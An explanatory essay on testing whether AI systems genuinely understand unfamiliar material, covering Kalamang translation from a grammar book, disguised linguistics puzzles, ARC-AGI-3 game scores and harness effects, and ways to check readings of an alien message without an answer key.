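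Testers would ask the AI in the artifact case to define "veth" and then decide which new cases count as vething. If it defines vething as two adults merging their memories into one offspring, but then counts an adult telling a child a story, it has contradicted itself. The testers can see this without knowing what the word means.

### A language from a book

A language that hardly appears in any training data is a fairer test of learning than a familiar concept. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has few speakers but has a 500-page grammar book. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put the book into a model's prompt and had the model translate between Kalamang and English. It translated much better with the book than without it. The model seemed to have learned a language by reading a grammar, as a linguist might.

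But a grammar book both explains how the language works and gives example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the explanations from the examples and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash in different combinations. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shared with a correct one.

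| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up most of the book, but adding them to the examples made almost no difference. The same was true for Nepali and Guarani, where the examples alone sometimes worked better than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation program on the example sentences. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book.

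The model could apparently still use grammatical information when it came attached to an example. Its score for translating into Kalamang rose by seven points when the examples included glosses, which label each part of a sentence. In the Kalamang for "the dog ate the fish", for example, the word for fish is *sor=at*, and the gloss marks *at* as the sign of an object. In another test, the model had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and one with its words in the wrong order. A short list of the language's grammatical features helped it more than the whole book did.

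The book may also have been hard to learn from, because its author wrote it for linguists, not for people who want to learn Kalamang. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might follow the explanations better. Other limitations of the original test include its small size (50 short sentences in each direction) and a human participant who could learn from the test items while translating them.

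The raw alien signal comes with no translated examples, which accounted for most of the model's success here. The Kalamang test also measures only whether a model can handle an unfamiliar language, since Kalamang speakers write about things already covered in the model's training data, such as dogs eating fish.

### Disguised puzzles and old libraries

Linguistics olympiads set puzzles in which contestants see a few sentences of an obscure language with translations and have to translate others. A model might do well because the language was in its training data. LingOly-TOO, a set of such puzzles for language models, disguises the spelling to make the language harder to recognise.

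In an invented example, *kalo* means "dog", *kaloti* "dogs", *mena* "house" and *menati* "houses". Anyone who sees that *-ti* forms the plural can solve the puzzle. Consistently replacing each letter with another could turn the four words into *puré*, *purégo*, *bisu* and *bisugo*. The plural ending is now *-go*, and the puzzle is as hard as before for someone who reasons from the examples, but a solver who had recognised the original language loses that advantage. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions is therefore a rough measure of how much it relied on recognition.

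The measure is rough because the model may receive a familiar spelling as one token and the disguised spelling as four, so it may do worse on the disguised version for reasons unrelated to memory or reasoning.

Disguising the spelling makes the language unfamiliar, but the ideas stay familiar. To test unfamiliar ideas, researchers can train a "vintage" language model, such as talkie, only on text from before a certain date and then introduce it to a later idea. People already know the right answers, which the model can't have read.

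Jet lag would make a good test for a model trained only on text up to 1930. That text would cover tiredness, time zones and aeroplanes, but would have no word for the effect of flying quickly across several time zones. Testers could write that "passengers who flew from New York to London were jet-lagged for three days", add a few more sentences, and then ask about a flight of the same length from London due south. A model that took the word to mean "worn out by a long journey" would say that those passengers would be jet-lagged too, while a model that had worked out the importance of local time would say that they wouldn't.

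This test comes closer to "veth" than the others do, because the model has to build an idea that nobody in its library had. One problem is that later text can leak into the library. A modern edition of a Victorian novel may have an introduction from 1985, and the model could learn a good deal about the future from a few thousand of these. Old libraries also contain the beginnings of later ideas, so success could mean that the idea was less new than it seemed. Finally, jet lag affects human bodies, which the old library describes in detail.

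### Games without instructions

The tests described so far all use language. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or choose a square. A model receives little instruction beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

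The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games so that players need only ideas people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some things pursue goals. It reports that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes. For each level,

score = (h / a)²

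where h is the number of moves a typical successful human tester needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that is slightly more efficient than the human baseline can earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first one, at human speed, gets 1/15 of the marks, or about 7%. A score of 50% is therefore not a measure of how many games the AI finished.

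| Model | Date in 2026 | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score on the standard setup rose from near zero to well over half in six months.

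The difference between Astra's two scores has to do with memory. OpenAI explained this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. The model reasons in private before each move, but the standard setup deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and the model's brief notes. The model therefore had to continue without remembering why it had made its earlier moves. When the record became too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

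OpenAI's setup keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. With those two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some coverage compared this with Opus 5's 30.2% on the standard setup, but Opus 5 had played a different set of games, which the foundation says is harder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a similar confusion in September, when many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups.

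A fairer comparison is between Astra's own scores at the same level of reasoning effort, which were 54.8% on the standard setup and 99.9% on OpenAI's. On the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning but only 17.5% with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to write its reasoning in its visible reply, which the setup keeps.

The low scores on the standard setup were therefore partly failures of performance. ARC Prize still thinks a generally intelligent system should manage with notes that it chooses for itself, and it now publishes both scores. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the series, accepts general settings that every customer can use, though not software made for these games. ARC Prize had found that on one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1%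 with a program that researchers had written after studying other games in the set. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the program. The 97.1% therefore seems to reflect mostly the researchers' understanding.

With OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Few people would have reached 99.9%, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra's notes also look like those of a player who has grasped the game. For example, it recorded that on turn 5 its piece was at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. In another game it used its own code for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them.

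This is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of some systems it has never encountered. It is harder to say how unfamiliar those systems were. The foundation had warned that developers could train models on imitations of its games, as it thinks they did with the older puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, the private collection of games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with two other models. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still. None of this shows that either company trained on such imitations.

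ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also let the player experiment. Astra can press a key to see what it does, but the AI with the alien message can't make an adult veth and see what happens.

### A test with no answer key

In every test so far, somebody knew the right answer. But no one on Earth knows what the artifact's makers meant by "veth", so the testers have to look for another way to detect a wrong reading.

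Testers could withhold part of the message before any AI sees it, then ask the AI to predict that part once it has settled on a reading. It would be best to withhold whole chapters, because a single missing pulse may be easy to guess from its neighbours. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, notes that the international principles for handling an alien signal encourage researchers to preserve the data and share it. Sharing allows others to check the work, but a published message would soon be in the training data of every new model, so the testers would have to act quickly.

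A model can predict orbits without having learned Newton's law, so good predictions alone don't show understanding. The predictions have to come from the AI's reading of the signal. One way to ensure this is to give a second AI the reading, but not the signal, and have it make the predictions.

Suppose there are two readings of "veth", storing food and merging memories. If vething merges memories, the sealed chapters may well mention a young one who knows about something that only its parents had seen. Call this event E, and suppose it has a probability of 0.2 on the memory reading and 0.01 on the food reading. The rule for updating the odds is

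new odds = old odds × P(E | memory) / P(E | food)

If the testers first thought the food reading was ten times as likely as the memory reading, the odds for the memory reading were 1 to 10. Finding E multiplies those odds by 20, to 2 to 1, so the memory reading is now twice as likely. With the raw signal, the AI must also commit to a dictionary before anyone opens the safe. Otherwise it could adjust its translation of the sealed chapters until they fitted.

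This calculation compares only readings that somebody has thought of, and a third might predict E just as well. To find more candidates, the testers could give the message to several AI systems without access to one another's output. Agreement would be encouraging if the systems were independent, but most language models are trained on much the same human text. Garrett warns that systems trained on human material may impose familiar interpretations on an alien signal, and that the results may be fluent, coherent and wrong. Five models might all translate the long cold as "winter" because people write more about winters than about ice ages.

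A control would help show how much of the agreement comes from the message. The testers could shuffle the passages of the signal, or generate a meaningless one with the same statistics, and give it to the same systems. If the systems again produce a story about families preparing for winter, they are supplying the story themselves. The testers could also write messages from invented worlds, where they know the answers, and measure how often systems that agree are right.

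Checks against the world are better still, because their results don't depend on human text. If the AI interprets the message as saying that the makers' planet circles a particular star every 212 days, astronomers can look for it. Garrett accepts that such claims could decide between rival readings but expects some to take years to check. Building something that the message describes might be quicker, but it would mean following instructions that nobody was sure they understood.

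A reading can pass nearly all of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose the AI has swapped the alien words for left and right. In its translation, every street in the city turns the wrong way, but the streets still join up, as they do in the mirror image of a map. The sealed chapters fit this translation because the AI reverses left and right there too. Other readers may suspect the swap, but they can't prove it from the description of the city.

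Something outside the text could. In 1957 the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that, when they lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei, more electrons came out in one direction than in the other. In a mirror the preference would be reversed, and nature doesn't contain the reversed version. If the message described this experiment, the AI could tell which alien word meant "left". (The artifact hasn't annihilated the shelf it sits on, so its makers presumably used ordinary matter, which the argument also requires.)

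No such experiment would settle what kind of document the message is. Imagine an alien who finds the Sherlock Holmes stories and takes them for police records. It could follow every sentence, make good guesses about a missing chapter and agree with all its colleagues. It would also find Baker Street if it visited London. Similarly, the AI might be right that "veth" means merging memories, and right about the planet and its long cold, without knowing whether any adult had ever done this or whether it was a story the makers told their young.
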